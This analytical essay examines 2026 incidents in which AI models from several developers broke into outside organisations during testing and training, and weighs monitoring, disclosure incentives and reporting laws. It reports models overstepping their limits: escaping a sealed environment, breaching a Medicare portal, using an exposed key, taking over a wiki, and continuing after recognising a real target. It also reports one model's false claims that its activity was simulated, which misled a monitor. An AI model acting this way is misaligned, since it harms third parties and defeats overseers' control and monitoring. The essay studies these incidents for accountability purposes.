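The similar incidents involving Claude, Gemini and Meta share a cause, because all three happened in tests run by one contractor, Irregular, which had left an internet connection open. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model also broke into an outside organisation during Irregular's tests. When Google's case became public, Irregular called it the "same issue" and denied that it was a materially separate incident, according to TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing*.

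Irregular has an obvious interest in saying this, but it is right when the question is whether AI companies' test environments are generally badly sealed or only Irregular's are. Once Anthropic had reported the open connection, similar reports from Irregular's other clients were about as likely in either case, so the likelihood ratio of each further report is close to 1. The Hugging Face attack is separate evidence, because those models exploited an unknown flaw to escape from an environment that was meant to be sealed.

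The shared mistake is still useful for comparing models, because it put models from several companies in much the same situation. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that it had reached a real company, and carried on. Google says that Gemini stopped in all three of its cases. The formula that BMW's engineers used for their sensors gives Opus 4.7 an estimated 17% chance of stopping next time and Gemini an 80% chance.

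That is some evidence of a real difference, but seven runs are very few, and the claim about Gemini comes from Google. Anthropic's research model also stopped, but in reruns it usually did not stop straight away. Nobody has published similar reruns for Gemini.

The incidents are also evidence about each company's monitoring. Anthropic had records of the January incident for about seven months before noticing it, and Google learned of its incidents from Irregular. Separate teams failed, but the failures may share a cause if both companies assumed that the contractor was watching. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that Irregular and the developers had not fully agreed on test procedures and safeguards (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*).

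The Medicare breach happened while OpenAI was training and testing a model on research questions about public statistics. The model broke into the portal while looking for figures on medical spending. Irregular was not involved, so the breach is separate evidence that OpenAI's models break into systems, and it shows that this can happen during a task unrelated to hacking.

OpenAI named four Australian agencies, but there were not four separate breaches. One agent tried and failed to get restricted data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then broke into the Medicare portal. At the Victorian health department, agents used an access key that someone had left exposed, and it is unclear how much of the information was meant to be accessible.

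Anthropic searched 481 million records, but most of them probably reveal little about what Claude does when it has the chance to attack, because a model without internet access couldn't have attacked anyone through it. The search also relied on Claude to recognise the attacks. It found all four known incidents, so the same formula gives an 83% chance that it would catch another. An observer who had expected three more incidents should then expect only half an incident, on average, to remain undiscovered.

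That estimate is probably optimistic, because Anthropic designed the search after studying incidents of this kind. Mythos 5's claims that everything was simulated had also misled one of Anthropic's other monitors. The result is still reassuring about further attacks like the known ones, but less so about other kinds of breach.

### Why a developer might keep quiet

Outsiders' reactions to breaches influence what developers disclose. Suppose a developer finds a breach that has at most a 6% chance of being discovered by anyone else, and that a known breach costs it $20 million in lost business, whoever reveals it. Disclosing the breach costs $20 million, while hiding it costs at most $1.2 million on average. If customers treat every breach as proof of bad character, they give the developer a strong reason to say nothing.

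Customers could instead punish concealment more heavily. But at a 6% chance of discovery, disclosure would be cheaper for the developer only if exposure cost more than $333 million. At a 50% chance, the threshold would be $40 million. Customers could also be more lenient about breaches that developers disclose themselves. The table of who reveals a breach suggests that this would often be the accurate response as well as the useful one.

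OpenAI has disclosed some incidents only after others reported them. CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* cites an intrusion into RubyGems, a library of software packages. OpenAI officials also knew that its agents had taken over a disused German wiki in the spring, but the company didn't disclose this until Reuters reported it in September. OpenAI said it hadn't done so earlier because the activity was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already described.

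Economists have an argument that companies should disclose bad news even without a legal duty. Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News* (1981), each developed a version of it. Suppose every developer knows that it has had between zero and four serious breaches, all five numbers are equally common, and a developer can prove its number or stay silent but can't lie:

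1. If all the developers stay silent, customers assume an average of two breaches each. Developers with none or one can look better by proving it, so they do.
2. Customers now know that a silent developer has two, three or four breaches, an average of three. Developers with two therefore disclose.
3. The remaining silent developers average 3.5 breaches, so those with three disclose as well.
4. Only developers with four breaches gain nothing from disclosing, so customers can assume the worst about anyone who stays silent.

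This is known as *unravelling*. It depends on customers being sure that the developer knows its own number. Ronald Dye showed in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) that a company can safely hide bad news if outsiders think it may have no news.

Suppose 30% of developers have a serious breach somewhere in their records, but only half of all developers have searched. Those that searched and found nothing announce it. The rest stay silent, either because they haven't searched or because they found a breach. A silent developer then has a 46% chance of having a breach in its records. That is higher than the 30% average but much lower than the 100% that would follow a confession, so developers that have found a breach keep quiet.

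If 95% of developers had searched, the figure for a silent developer would rise to 90%. The industry moved in that direction in the summer of 2026. After OpenAI's disclosure, every large developer had an obvious reason to check its records, and Irregular told its affected clients what to look for. By September, Google was one of the few major developers that had not disclosed an incident of this kind, and its silence should have seemed more suspicious than it would have in June.

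Unravelling also requires proof. A developer can announce that it searched and found nothing, but outsiders can't tell a thorough search from a poor one. Anthropic searched in good faith in July and still missed an entire set of records.

On 16 September, OpenAI published rules for its disclosures along with six reports of AI misbehaviour. An incident can qualify for disclosure even if it caused no harm and isn't part of a pattern, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. Google's reason for not announcing the Gemini break-ins would therefore not be enough to justify withholding them under OpenAI's rules.

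OpenAI still decides which incidents to investigate and publish, and it warned that the six cases don't show how often its models misbehave. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* reports that OpenAI discovered some of them on 25 May, almost four months before they became public. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* quotes OpenAI as saying that the industry has no common standard for such disclosures.

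### What reporting duties and outside investigators would change

A legal duty to report can make disclosure depend less on a developer's character. California's Senate Bill 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

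The definition is narrow. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and the loss of control or theft of a model if someone is killed or injured as a result. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it. Nobody has reported an injury from the 2026 break-ins, so most of them probably fell outside the duty. The reports are exempt from public records requests, and the state will publish only anonymised summaries. These could help observers estimate how common such incidents are, but not decide which developer to trust.

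The European Union's AI Act has a wider duty, which requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The Act's accompanying code of practice sets a five-day limit for a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach. It is less clear how the duty applies to an unreleased research model, such as the one that broke into the Medicare portal. Australia had no dedicated AI safety law in 2026, although its government plans to introduce one in 2027.

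Deadlines like these start when the developer discovers or becomes aware of an incident. With a 15-day limit, Services Australia would have received its warning about two weeks earlier, but OpenAI would still have taken nearly eight weeks to find the breach. Such a deadline might even discourage developers from looking for breaches. A reporting duty therefore works better if developers must also monitor their systems and keep records.

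Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the tools their agents used, and give these to investigators on request. Public incident databases rarely contain such details because companies contribute voluntarily and consider the material sensitive.

Outside investigators with access to those records would remove much of the careless developer's advantage. If they found 90% of both developers' breaches in the opening example, the careless developer would have a known breach in 27% of quarters and the careful one in 1.8%, so the likelihood ratio would again be 15. Investigators could also confirm that a search that found nothing was thorough, which would leave developers less excuse for staying silent.

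Anthropic's agreement to open its records to METR partly achieves this. It runs for eight weeks, with an option to extend. It led Anthropic to find the fourth incident before the investigation began, while preparing the records. But the agreement is voluntary, and a developer with more to hide could decline to sign one.

Regulators' interest in the same records may make developers less willing to share them with evaluators. The US Federal Trade Commission, which is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, plans to request information from METR. Brinsa points out that evaluations meant to reassure the public could then become evidence against the companies. That risk might also deter developers from misleading their customers.

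American aviation reduces this problem by protecting people who report their own mistakes. A pilot who breaks a rule can usually avoid a penalty by reporting it within ten days to a programme run by NASA, unless the violation was deliberate or involved a crime or an accident. A similar rule giving AI developers ten days from discovery could have protected Anthropic, which reported the incidents on 30 July, six days after finding them. It would not have protected OpenAI, which emailed Services Australia at least 29 days after finding the breach.
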